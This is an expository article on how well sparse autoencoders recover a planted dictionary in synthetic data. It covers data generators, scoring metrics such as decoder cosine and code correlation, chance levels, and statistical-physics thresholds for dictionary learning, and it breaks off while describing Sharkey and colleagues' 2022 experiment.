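# How well sparse autoencoders recover a known dictionary: recovery curves on synthetic data

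## The experiment: a known dictionary, an autoencoder and a recovery score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild its own input while only a few of its hidden units are active. Researchers use SAEs mostly to study the internals of larger neural networks. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. An SAE trained on millions of these vectors breaks each one into a handful of parts. Ideally, each part corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

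This use rests on the hypothesis that each concept, or feature, has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if few of them are present at once; researchers call this superposition. The full set of directions is the dictionary. An SAE that works as intended recovers the dictionary from the activation vectors alone.

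It is very hard to check whether an SAE has found the right directions in a language model, but easy on artificial data, where the experimenter picks the dictionary of directions beforehand. Researchers often plot the results as a recovery curve, which shows a score for how much of the dictionary the SAE found against one quantity that the experimenter varies, such as the number of training samples.

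### Unknown features and planted ones

Nobody knows the true directions inside a language model, or how many there are, so people who build SAEs grade them by proxy. They measure how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, or whether a written description of a hidden unit predicts when that unit is active. Decode Research built *SynthSAEBench*, a suite of synthetic tests, partly because such proxies are too noisy to distinguish a better design from a merely different one.

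Noise may be a smaller problem than scores that stay high when the directions are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real language models while holding either the directions or the firing patterns at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while normal SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. If a score barely drops when the directions are close to random, a high score is poor evidence that the directions are right. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that a feature can fit its verbal description well without the network using it.

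Comparing SAEs with each other also doesn't show whether they found the true directions. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts sometimes share as little as 30% of their directions, and Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) start from this result in *Position*. The two SAEs may have found different parts of one much larger dictionary, or at least one of them may have found meaningless directions, and we can't tell which from the activations alone.

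A planted dictionary removes this guesswork because the experimenter knows which features went into every sample and how strongly. The experimenter draws a set of directions, mixes them into artificial activation vectors, trains an SAE on the mixtures and compares what it learned with the original set. The experimenter can also change one property of the data while leaving the rest alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe this as a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails when the data really are sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a language model, where they may not be. Success on artificial data is much weaker evidence that an SAE will work on a language model. As they concede, nobody knows how many features or how much correlation between them would make the artificial data resemble a real model's activations.

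### Making the data

Each artificial activation vector x comes from the formula

x = Da = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is a list of d numbers. The matrix D is the planted dictionary, and its m columns v₁ to vₘ are the feature directions. The list a contains m activities, nearly all of them zero.

The experimenter first generates the directions, usually by drawing d independent normal random numbers for each column and dividing the column by its length. This gives a unit vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. In a space of many dimensions, two such vectors are nearly perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also push the directions slightly further apart with 100 steps of optimisation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) normalises the rows of the matrix instead of its columns, so its planted features differ somewhat in length.

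The directions then stay fixed, and the experimenter decides which features fire in each sample. In the simplest scheme, each of the m features fires independently with probability k/m, so k are active on average. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) sets the probability at 1/32 for 256 features, so eight fire on average. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) instead activates exactly k features every time. Some concepts in real text are much more common than others, so some generators make a few features frequent and most of them rare. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) varies this imbalance from none to a steep Zipf law, in which a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. SynthSAEBench also arranges many of its features in trees, where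 a child can fire only if its parent does.

The last setting is the strength of each active feature. Plascencia draws it uniformly between 1 and 2, so no active feature is faint. Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw it between 0 and 1, so many active features are faint and hard to tell from the overlap of other features. O'Neill and colleagues use normal random numbers, which are negative half the time. This handicaps an SAE whose hidden units cannot go below zero, because each unit can represent a feature's positive strengths or its negative ones, but not both.

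None of these generators adds noise. The problem is hard because features outnumber dimensions. For example, a plane could have three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the first fires with strength 2 and the third with strength 1, the sample is (2.6, 0.8). The first two directions, with strengths 2.6 and 0.8, give the same sample, also using two features, so one sample isn't enough to tell which pair was active. Across many samples, some have a single active feature and lie exactly on one of three rays, which reveals the directions. But with Plascencia's 256 independent features, only about one sample in 400 has exactly one active feature, so a learner has to rely on weaker patterns in the other samples.

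Five numbers describe each experiment: the data dimension d, the number of planted features m, the mean number of features active per sample k, the number of training samples P, and the number of hidden units in the SAE M. Plascencia's basic setting has d = 64, m = 256, k = 8, P = 262,144 and M = 256.

- The measurement ratio α = d/m is 64/256 = 0.25, a quarter of a dimension per planted feature. Its inverse, the overcompleteness m/d, is 4.
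- The density ρ = k/m is 8/256, or about 0.03.
- The sample ratio P/m is 1,024 training samples per planted feature.
- The width ratio M/m is 1, which is called matched width. With 512 hidden units it would be 2.

The ratios are more useful than the raw numbers for comparing experiments of different sizes, and the thresholds that statistical physics predicts for this problem are stated in terms of them. The main generators lie far apart:

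| Generator | d | m | k | α = d/m | ρ = k/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, basic setting | 8 | 16 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sample-count sweep | 47 | 100 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Plascencia, without nested features | 64 | 256 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072 to 12,288 | 60 | 0.25 to 0.063 | 0.020 to 0.005 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
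| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.031 | 0.006 |

The number of training samples per planted feature varies even more. It ranges from one to a thousand in the sweep by Barin-Pacela and colleagues and is about 12,000 in the standard SynthSAEBench protocol.

### The autoencoder and its sparsity rules

An SAE turns x into a code z, a list of M numbers, and then turns the code back into an estimate x̂ of the input:

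z = σ(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Wz + c

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the input by a matrix E, adds an offset b for each hidden unit, and applies a nonlinear function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder, with a matrix W of M columns and an offset c, which some versions omit. A latent is one hidden unit, and its decoder column wⱼ is the SAE's estimate of one feature direction. If training recovered the dictionary perfectly, the columns of W would be the columns of D, possibly in a different order.

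Training adjusts E, W, b and c to make a loss small. In its general form the loss is

|x − x̂|² + λS(z)

averaged over the training samples. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the price. The planted dictionary appears nowhere in this loss. The SAE sees only x, and recovery of D is a hoped-for side effect of rebuilding x sparsely.

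The oldest design takes σ to be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S to be the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. An SAE could lower this penalty without making its codes sparser by lengthening the decoder columns and shrinking the codes, so experimenters usually hold the columns at unit length. The penalty also increases with the size of the active entries as well as their number, which shrinks the codes of features that the SAE has correctly identified.

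TopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed number of active latents, chosen by the experimenter. It keeps that many of the largest hidden values for each sample and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same cut across a batch, which fixes the average number of active latents per sample but lets complex samples use more than simple ones. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. Its training also penalizes the number of active latents.

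A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss so that each of several nested groups of latents must reconstruct the input on its own. In SynthSAEBench, the groups are the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, and all 4,096. This pushes common, general features into the early latents. Some experiments also include a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

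All these designs except matching pursuit compute the code in a single pass through the encoder. Solving an optimisation problem for each input can give better codes, and this difference in quality is called the amortisation gap.

### Scoring the recovery

The simplest score takes each planted direction vᵢ and looks for the latent that points most nearly the same way. Its measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones:

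best-match cosine of vᵢ = the largest value, over all j, of (vᵢ · wⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |wⱼ|)

Korznikov and colleagues use this score, which they credit to Sharkey and colleagues (2022). Its weakness is that one latent can be the best match for several features. If a latent lies midway between two perpendicular planted directions, for example, its cosine with each is 0.71. The score counts 0.71 twice, even though the SAE has merged the two features into one latent.

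One-to-one matching prevents the double counting. The Hungarian algorithm pairs planted features with latents, using none twice, to get the highest total cosine similarity. In the example, only one of the two features keeps its 0.71, and the other is paired with an unrelated latent. The decoder cosine is the mean cosine over the matched pairs. Most versions ignore the sign, so a latent pointing exactly opposite to its feature counts as a perfect match.

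An SAE narrower than the planted dictionary can have a decoder cosine of 1 without recovering every planted feature, because the score averages over only M matched pairs and leaves out planted features without a partner. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a "perfect oracle" whose 4,096 latents copy the first 4,096 of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 planted directions. It scores exactly 1 by construction, although three quarters of the planted features have no latent.

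An average can also hide that some features were found precisely while others were missed entirely, so some experimenters report the fraction of planted features that score above a threshold. The choice of threshold matters. Plascencia requires a cosine of at least 0.95 (an angle of at most 18 degrees) under one-to-one matching, and calls recovery full only when all 256 features pass. Korznikov and colleagues report how many features exceed 0.8, which allows angles of up to 37 degrees.

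These scores measure only the decoder. Code correlation tests the whole SAE. It is the correlation, across many samples, between the true activity aᵢ of a planted feature and the activity zⱼ of its matched latent. It ignores overall scale, so uniform shrinkage doesn't lower it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain that both kinds of score are necessary because code correlation alone can't distinguish a bad encoder from a bad dictionary. If decoder cosine is high and code correlation is low, the dictionary is good and the encoder is at fault, but if decoder cosine is low, the directions are wrong.

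Papers use "MCC" for both quantities. Song and colleagues expand it as "mean correlation coefficient", a term from independent component analysis (a family of methods for unmixing signals), and define it as the absolute cosine between matched dictionary columns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do the same. Barin-Pacela and colleagues define MCC as the correlation between codes. Choi and colleagues also correlate codes, but they expand MCC as "mean coefficient correlation" and report decoder cosine separately. O'Neill and colleagues use MCC as the name of a single formula that they apply to both codes and dictionary vectors.

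Decoder cosine and code correlation can differ enough to mislead. For a single ReLU SAE trained on 3,072 planted features, Choi and colleagues report a decoder cosine of 0.983 and a code correlation of 0.833. Someone who mistook the code correlation for the decoder cosine would conclude that the dictionary was mediocre when it was almost perfect. Two code correlations may not be strictly comparable either. Choi and colleagues pair features with latents by their directions and then correlate the codes, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues choose the pairing that maximises the correlation itself, which can only raise the result.

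Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for its nearest planted feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires, and F1 combines the two. Their "uniqueness" score is the number of different planted features that are the nearest match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.

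Explained variance makes no use of the planted dictionary, which is why researchers can also compute it on language models:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (total variance of x)

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. On its own, explained variance is very weak evidence of recovery. A ReLU SAE with 2d latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each coordinate axis, reconstructs every input perfectly without having learned anything about D. The failure is visible only in its codes, where about half the latents are active. Explained variance therefore needs to be read together with L0, the mean number of active latents per sample. Even an SAE with the right L0 can reconstruct fairly well from wrong directions.

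### The score that chance alone produces

A cosine of 0.4 sounds like partial success. In 64 dimensions it is roughly what random directions achieve.

To see why, take one planted direction and M latents pointing at random. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/d. (The squared cosines of a unit vector with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average.) For large d its distribution is close to a normal curve, so the probability that one cosine exceeds a value t is roughly exp(−dt²/2), apart from a factor that changes slowly. Among M latents, about M · exp(−dt²/2) exceed t. The largest cosine should lie near the value of t at which this expected number falls to one, and solving for t gives

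chance level ≈ √(2 ln M / d)

For d = 64 and M = 256, this is √(11.09/64), or about 0.42. For d = 768 and M = 12,288, it is about 0.16. Dimension affects the value far more than width does, because M enters only through its logarithm.

The neglected factor makes the formula run somewhat high at finite size. The average maximum is nearer 0.35 in the first setting and 0.14 in the second. Ignoring the sign of the cosine doubles the number of chances, which adds about 0.02 in the first setting and less than 0.01 in the second. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact law, which they use to measure how much planted directions overlap each other: the squared cosine follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2, and raising its distribution function to the power of the number of competitors gives the distribution of the maximum. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions the exact average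 is about 0.15, against 0.16 from the formula above. (The shortcut they print, √(ln m / d), lacks the factor of 2 and gives only 0.11.)

One-to-one matching lowers the chance level further. With as many random latents as planted features, only about 63% of the latents are the best match for at least one feature, so at least 37% of the features must be paired with a latent that isn't their best match. With hundreds of latents, though, the next-best cosine is usually not much lower.

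Comparing a score with its chance level can change how we interpret it. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derived the chance level in a similar way, and the result matched simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03% for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. Liu then compared TopK SAEs trained from different random starts on a small transformer with d = 128. Their mean best-match cosine levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value of about 0.30 for random dictionaries.

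Besides random directions, latents that mix several features can also get middling scores. A latent that copies one training sample with eight equally strong features has a cosine of about 1/√8, or 0.35, with each of them, and a latent that blends two features in equal parts has a cosine of about 0.71 with both. In 64 dimensions, a typical best-match cosine of 0.5 or 0.6 is therefore better than chance but still far from recovery.

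## The recovery curve that statistical physics predicts

Physicists have calculated how a recovery curve should rise from chance level for a learner that makes the best possible use of its samples. They predict a sudden jump. The learner recovers nothing until it has a certain number of samples per planted feature, and everything once it has more. The curve for an efficient algorithm also jumps, but at a larger number of samples.

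### Counting the unknowns

P samples of d numbers each give the learner dP numbers to work with. From these it has to find the dictionary, which has dm entries, and the activities, of which about kP are nonzero. Exact recovery needs at least as many known numbers as unknown ones:

dP ≥ dm + kP

Collecting the terms in P and dividing by m gives a minimum sample ratio:

P/m ≥ d/(d − k) = 1/(1 − k/d) = α/(α − ρ)

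Take d = 50, m = 100 and k = 10. The ratio k/d is 0.2, so the minimum is 1/0.8 = 1.25 samples per feature, or 125 samples. These supply 6,250 numbers, exactly enough for 5,000 dictionary entries and 1,250 activities. (Fixing every direction at unit length removes 100 unknowns and lowers the minimum to 123. The correction matters less as d grows.)

Of the d numbers in each sample, k are needed to determine the sample's own activities, which leaves d − k to determine the dictionary. If k is as large as d, none are left and no number of samples is enough. If k is much smaller than d, the minimum is barely above one sample per feature. It can't fall below one because, with only m samples, a dictionary that copied them would rebuild each one perfectly from a single active feature.

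The count leaves out the information needed to specify which features are active in each sample. In the example, this takes about 47 bits per sample, roughly the combined precision of two ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers. A number without noise has unlimited digits, so in theory these bits are negligible, but they aren't when the data is noisy or coarsely rounded.

Counting gives only a minimum number of samples, and for a long time the proven guarantees required far more. Sakata and Kabashima (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, start from a proof by Aharon and colleagues that, when k is small enough, it suffices to have (k + 1) times as many samples as there are ways to choose k features out of m. For m = 100 and k = 10, this is about 190 trillion samples. A later theorem reduced the requirement to the order of dm samples for most dictionaries, if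 the activities are very sparse. Sakata and Kabashima asked whether on the order of m samples might be enough, as the count suggests.

### A student who knows the rules

To answer this they used what physicists call the teacher-student setting, which *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) describes in general form. A teacher draws the dictionary and the activities at random, mixes them and gives the resulting samples to a student. The student knows the distributions that the teacher drew from, but not the draws. It uses the samples to compute the probability of every candidate dictionary, then reports their probability-weighted average. No other estimate has a smaller expected squared error, so this student is the Bayes-optimal learner.

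In Sakata and Kabashima's version, the dictionary is uniformly random, with columns of fixed length. Each activity is zero with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise a normal random number, so it can have either sign. There is no noise. *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2013) covers nearly the same problem, and *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* (Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues, 2016) covers it at much greater length. Both papers draw the dictionary entries from a normal distribution and allow for noise.

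All of them study very large problems, in which d, m, k and P grow together while α, ρ and P/m stay fixed. As the problem grows, chance affects the recovery error less, until two random dictionaries of the same proportions give practically the same error. The error then depends only on the ratios and can be plotted as a curve.

Zdeborová and Krzakala distinguish two ways the student can fail. The samples may not contain enough information to determine the answer, or they may contain enough but no efficient algorithm can extract it. Only a lack of information can stop the Bayes-optimal learner, because it is assumed to have unlimited computation and averages over far more candidates than a real computer could process.

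### What the replica method computes

Physicists give each candidate (a dictionary together with a set of activities) a weight equal to its prior probability times its fit to the samples. The sum of the weights is Z. The logarithm of Z, divided by m², is the free entropy φ, from which they can derive the student's error.

The difficulty is averaging log Z over random samples. The replica method gets round it with the identity

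log Z = the limit, as n goes to 0, of (Zⁿ − 1)/n

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies ("replicas") of the student, all working from the same samples, and its average is feasible to compute. Physicists then treat n as continuous and let it shrink to zero. This step isn't rigorous, but it has a good record. Kabashima and colleagues list several results, including some on error-correcting codes and random logic problems, that physicists found with such methods and mathematicians later proved.

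For dictionary learning, the calculation boils down to two numbers. Let u be the overlap between the student's dictionary and the true one, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, and let v be the same for the activities, scaled to the same range. In the noiseless case they must satisfy

u = A/(1 + A), with A = (P/m) · v/(1 − uv)

v = F(B), with B = (α/ρ) · u/(1 − uv)

F(B) is the overlap that the best possible denoiser reaches when each activity is corrupted by normal noise, with signal-to-noise ratio B for the active ones. The quantity 1 − uv is the share of the samples' variance that the student can't yet explain, and it acts as noise on everything else. A better dictionary therefore gives better estimates of the activities, which give a better dictionary, and this feedback makes the curve jump.

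The two equations can have several solutions at once, each with its own free entropy φ. A solution's total weight is proportional to exp(m²φ), so the solution with the highest φ is by far the most probable. With m = 1,000, a solution whose φ is 0.001 higher than another's is e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable.

### Impossible, hard and easy

Sakata and Kabashima worked out the case α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, where the dictionary has twice as many features as dimensions and k is 40% of d. φ can be plotted as a curve against overlap, and the student searches for the highest peak of that curve.

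With few samples, the only peak is at zero overlap. Sakata and Kabashima call this the failure solution, because the student has learned nothing about any direction. At P/m = 1.667, a success solution appears, with u = v = 1. Without noise, its peak is infinitely high, so the ideal student moves there at once and the error drops from its maximum to zero. The threshold is α/(α − ρ), the same as the counting bound. In this theory, a student with unlimited computing time can therefore recover the dictionary from the minimum number of samples.

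A practical algorithm can't inspect the whole landscape. Approximate message passing (AMP) starts with almost no overlap and alternates between estimating the activities from its current dictionary and estimating the dictionary from those activities. It tracks the uncertainty of each estimate and corrects for the influence of its own earlier guesses. In the large-size theory, the two equations above also predict its progress, since putting the current u and v on the right gives their next values on the left. Krzakala and colleagues showed that these steps amount to walking uphill on the landscape. AMP therefore stops at the first peak it reaches, even if another is much higher.

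How many samples does AMP need to get away from zero? When u and v are tiny, F(B) is approximately ρB, so v is about αu and the next u is about (P/m)αu. A small overlap grows only if (P/m)α is greater than 1, or

P/m > 1/α = m/d

AMP therefore needs more samples per feature than there are features per dimension, no matter how sparse the activities are. For α = 0.5, it needs more than 2.0 samples per feature.

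Between 2.0 and 3.841 samples per feature, AMP stops at a middle solution that only partly overlaps with the true dictionary. Above 3.841, that solution disappears and AMP reaches the true dictionary. For a dictionary of 1,000 features, recovery is impossible below 1,667 samples and easy above 3,841. The range between them is the hard region, where the samples determine the dictionary but AMP doesn't find it.

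Krzakala and colleagues expect random sampling methods that move by small steps to get trapped there in the same way, and Kabashima and colleagues expect the same of a large class of known algorithms. Zdeborová and Krzakala relate the trap to metastability in physics, the effect that keeps very pure water liquid below its freezing point. These expectations come from experience with similar problems and don't rule out a cleverer method. The theory doesn't cover the gradient training of an SAE.

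A variant called blind calibration, in which the student also receives a noisy copy of the true dictionary, gives further evidence that the obstacle is the search. The ideal student's threshold for exact recovery stays at α/(α − ρ) unless the copy is perfect. But the copy greatly helps AMP, which needs fewer samples the better the copy is. If the activities are sparse enough, a nearly perfect copy lowers AMP's threshold to the ideal student's.

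### When more samples cannot help

Sakata and Kabashima's main result is that a number of samples proportional to m is enough whenever α exceeds ρ, that is, whenever d exceeds k. They also define a second, higher threshold, α_M(ρ), above which the middle solution disappears once there are enough samples. Below this threshold, the middle solution always remains and AMP fails no matter how much data it has.

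The reason is visible in the equations. As P/m grows without limit, u approaches 1, and what remains is

v = F((α/ρ)/(1 − v))

This is the equation for finding the activities when the dictionary is already known. Below α_M(ρ), it has a second solution that estimates the activities poorly, and AMP stops there even when it is given the true dictionary. More training samples can't fix this because they can only improve the dictionary.

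Kabashima and colleagues drew the phase diagram for α = 0.5. The table combines values from that diagram with values from Sakata and Kabashima, all in samples per planted feature.

| Density ρ | k/d | Ideal student | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | between 2 and 3.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.67 | 3.84 |
| 0.317 | 0.63 | 2.73 | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 1 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

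AMP needs twice as many samples as the ideal student even when ρ is close to zero, where very sparse activities should make the problem easy. This follows from the m/d rule. With two features per dimension, AMP's recovery can't rise above zero with fewer than two samples per feature. For the 100-feature example, where ρ is 0.1, the theory predicts that AMP needs between 200 and 384 samples, compared with 125 for the ideal student.

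The results so far assume that the student is given the distribution from which the teacher draws the activities. In earlier work, Sakata and Kabashima analysed a cruder learner, which minimises squared error over the dictionary and activities, subject to a cap on the number of nonzero activities. It also succeeds with a number of samples proportional to m, but only if α is well above ρ and also above α_M(ρ). An SAE resembles this learner more than it resembles the ideal student, since its loss also combines squared error with a sparsity rule. A wrong density alone seems less harmful. When Sakata and Kabashima gave the student a density of 0.8 or 1.5 times the true one, the perfect solution still existed, although the error was larger where recovery was incomplete.

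Noise also changes the curve. With a little noise, the jump remains, but the error after the jump is about as large as the noise instead of zero. For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, Kabashima and colleagues found that noise with a variance of 0.01, only 5% of the variance of the samples, removes the jump, and the error falls smoothly as the number of samples grows. The main synthetic tests of SAEs add no noise, so they are a good place to look for a jump.

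### AMP on problems of ordinary size

The thresholds apply to infinitely large problems. When the same physicists ran AMP on problems small enough for a computer, it didn't reproduce the predicted curve for dictionary learning.

Krzakala and colleagues got good results for blind calibration when the student's copy of the dictionary was off by about 1% and by about 10%. With few samples, the error agreed very well with the prediction. With many samples, it deviated by an amount roughly proportional to η/m, where η measures the noise in the copy. This deviation is harmless when the copy is good. However, dictionary learning is the limit in which the copy is pure noise and η is infinite, and they report that they couldn't yet solve it efficiently.

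Three years later, Kabashima and colleagues still could not get AMP to match the theory. Updating all the estimates at once made it unstable. Updating them one after another removed most of the instability, but it was too slow for large problems, and in small ones finite-size errors spoiled the results. They also report that AMP often got the activities of a very small number of "rogue" samples wrong, which was enough to corrupt the dictionary. A more robust implementation by Parker, Schniter and Cevher, which takes smaller steps when needed, also fell short of the theory on dictionary learning.

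So 3.841 is a calculated number that has not been tested by experiment. An SAE that needs more samples than this may still have done at least as well as AMP would on the same data.

### How far to trust the curve

Kabashima and colleagues wrongly conjectured that their equations were exact for very large problems. *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* (Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake. Three of its four authors had helped derive the original equations.

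The derivation arranges the samples in a table with d rows and P columns and treats all its entries as jointly normal. Each entry is close to normal because it is a sum of many small contributions, but the entries are not jointly normal because all dP of them come from the same m features. If the table were jointly normal with uncorrelated entries, the product of the four entries where two rows and two columns cross would average to zero. For entries of unit variance, the true average is 1/m, because a single feature can contribute to all four. Each such correlation is negligible, but there are about d²P² of them, and together they change the result.

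Maillard and colleagues wrote φ as a series of corrections. The series up to second order reproduces the old equations. In dictionary learning, the next correction that matters appears at fourth order, and in general it doesn't vanish as the problem grows. So the equations for u and v don't track AMP exactly either, even on an infinitely large problem.

Maillard and colleagues measured the error of the approximation behind the old thresholds only in an easier problem, removing noise from a symmetric matrix made of normally distributed random factors. The approximation was good when the factors were strongly overcomplete and got worse as they became less so. This is mildly encouraging for SAEs, whose dictionaries usually have many more features than dimensions. But the test involved no sparsity, and the error was measured on the cleaned matrix rather than the factors, so it is weak evidence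 about where the jump in dictionary recovery occurs.

Repairing the theory has been hard. Barbier and Macris (2021), in *Statistical limits of dictionary learning*, replaced the two overlaps with whole distributions of eigenvalues or singular values. They believe the resulting formulas are exact but did not solve them, so they give no new value for any dictionary-learning threshold. Maillard and colleagues tried to turn their corrected equations for the symmetric problem into an algorithm by simple iteration, but the algorithm either diverged or collapsed to zero overlap.

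More recent work returns to the symmetric problem, in which the learner sees a noisy version of a matrix multiplied by its own transpose. In *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024) ran simulations that point to a sharp transition. Below it, the learner can do no better than if the hidden factor were made of normal random numbers. Such a factor looks statistically the same after any rotation, so nobody could recover its individual columns. Above the transition, the factor's difference from normal random numbers starts to show, and recovering the factor becomes possible in principle, though the better solution is hard for algorithms to find. The researchers conjecture that their main equations are exact in only part of the phase diagram, and use a different argument for the rest.

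Some parts of the curve are therefore more reliable than others. The counting bound is safe as a minimum because it doesn't depend on the replica method. The claim that the ideal student reaches this bound is a conjecture, but a plausible one, since the replica calculation gives the same number by a different method. Results on many simpler problems support the general picture of a hard region followed by an easy one. The exact position of AMP's threshold is the least reliable part, so a difference of a few tenths between 3.841 and an experimental result would mean very little.

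### When the dictionary is already known

The limit at ρ = 0.317 in the table is better established because it comes from compressed sensing, where mathematicians have proved the equations that track AMP. Compressed sensing is the problem of finding a sparse code when the dictionary is known. The learner has a single sample of d numbers and must find the k nonzero entries of a code of length m, so the limit doesn't depend on the number of training samples.

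A popular method is to choose the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce the sample exactly. It can be used without knowing how the activities are distributed. The oldest SAEs use the same sum as their L1 penalty. Donoho and Tanner found that for large random dictionaries the method either almost always succeeds or almost always fails, with a sharp boundary between the two.

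One can locate the boundary by following an algorithm that solves the problem in rounds. Suppose that at some point the estimate of every entry contains normal noise of standard deviation s. The algorithm sets entries smaller than τs to zero and shrinks the others by τs. Measured in units of s², a strongly active entry then has an average squared error of 1 + τ², from the noise and the shrinkage. An inactive entry has a smaller error, from noise that leaks over the threshold. The errors of m entries fall on only d dimensions, so the noise variance in the next round is the average error divided by α. The noise dies out if the average error is below α, and with the best choice of τ the boundary is

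α = the minimum over τ of ρ(1 + τ²) + 2(1 − ρ)[(1 + τ²)Q(τ) − τg(τ)]

where Q(τ) is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds τ, and g(τ) is the height of the normal curve at τ.

For ρ = 0.1, the minimum is about 0.33, at τ = 1.15. With 100 features, 10 of them active, the L1 method therefore needs about 33 dimensions. For very small ρ, the formula approaches 2ρ ln(1/ρ), or d ≈ 2k ln(m/k). At ρ = 0.1, this approximation gives 46 dimensions, which is much too high.

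At α = 0.5, the L1 method works up to a density of about 0.19. AMP with the correct distribution of activities works up to 0.317, and the counting limit is 0.5. If the method can assume that activities are nonnegative, as they are in most SAE tests, the L1 limit rises to about 0.28. These limits apply to per-sample inference even when the true dictionary is known. At higher densities, an SAE could still have the right decoder columns, but this kind of inference would fail to recover the exact codes.

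The same scaling appears in networks that store features as well as in methods that read them. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained a small network to compress 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at once, into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. With too few dimensions, the network assigned directions to some features and dropped the rest. It stored all of them only above a critical number of dimensions, which grew in proportion to k ln(m/k). If larger networks behave similarly, planted dictionaries far too crowded for compressed sensing may also be poor models of what a network contains.

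### Why a real transition sharpens with size

Every experiment has a finite number of features, so every measured recovery curve is smooth to some degree. A transition differs from a gradual improvement in that its curve gets steeper as the whole problem grows and the ratios stay the same.

The counting bound shows this most simply. In the example with 100 features, 125 samples contain 1,250 active entries on average, with a standard deviation of about 34 if features fire independently. Each additional active entry adds one unknown, and each additional sample supplies 40 numbers beyond what its own activities use up, so the break-even point varies by a little under one sample between random draws. If d, m and k are all ten times larger, the break-even point rises to 1,250 samples but still varies by a little under one sample, so the variation falls from 0.7% of the threshold to 0.07%.

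When single samples are decoded with a known dictionary, the transition sharpens much more slowly as the number of features grows. With 100 features and ρ = 0.1, a typical sample has between 7 and 13 active features. By the L1 formula, decoding these samples requires about 26 to 39 dimensions, so the success rate climbs gradually over that range. With 10,000 features, a typical sample has 970 to 1,030 active features and requires about 3,220 to 3,350 dimensions. Having a hundred times as many features makes the transition only ten times as sharp relative to its position. A score based on codes can therefore rise gradually in a small experiment even where the theory predicts a jump.

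Guo and colleagues note the same caveat about their own transition, which is strictly sharp only in the limit of many features, dimensions and active features. So a smooth curve measured at one size is compatible with either explanation. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to repeat the sweep at several sizes with α, ρ and P/m held fixed, and check whether the rise gets steeper around the same point.

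## The first maps over width and sparsity penalty (2022)

The current use of SAEs on language models owes much to an experiment with a planted dictionary, run at a single size. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) trained a grid of SAEs with different widths and L1 penalty strengths, and measured how well each one recovered the dictionary. Over a large part of the grid, the decoder columns came close to the planted directions, although the researchers had thought it quite possible that the SAEs would reconstruct the data from the wrong ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches in parallel.

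### The data and the loss

The planted dictionary had 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, so α was 0.5. On average five features fired per sample, so ρ was about 0.01. The strength of each active feature was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

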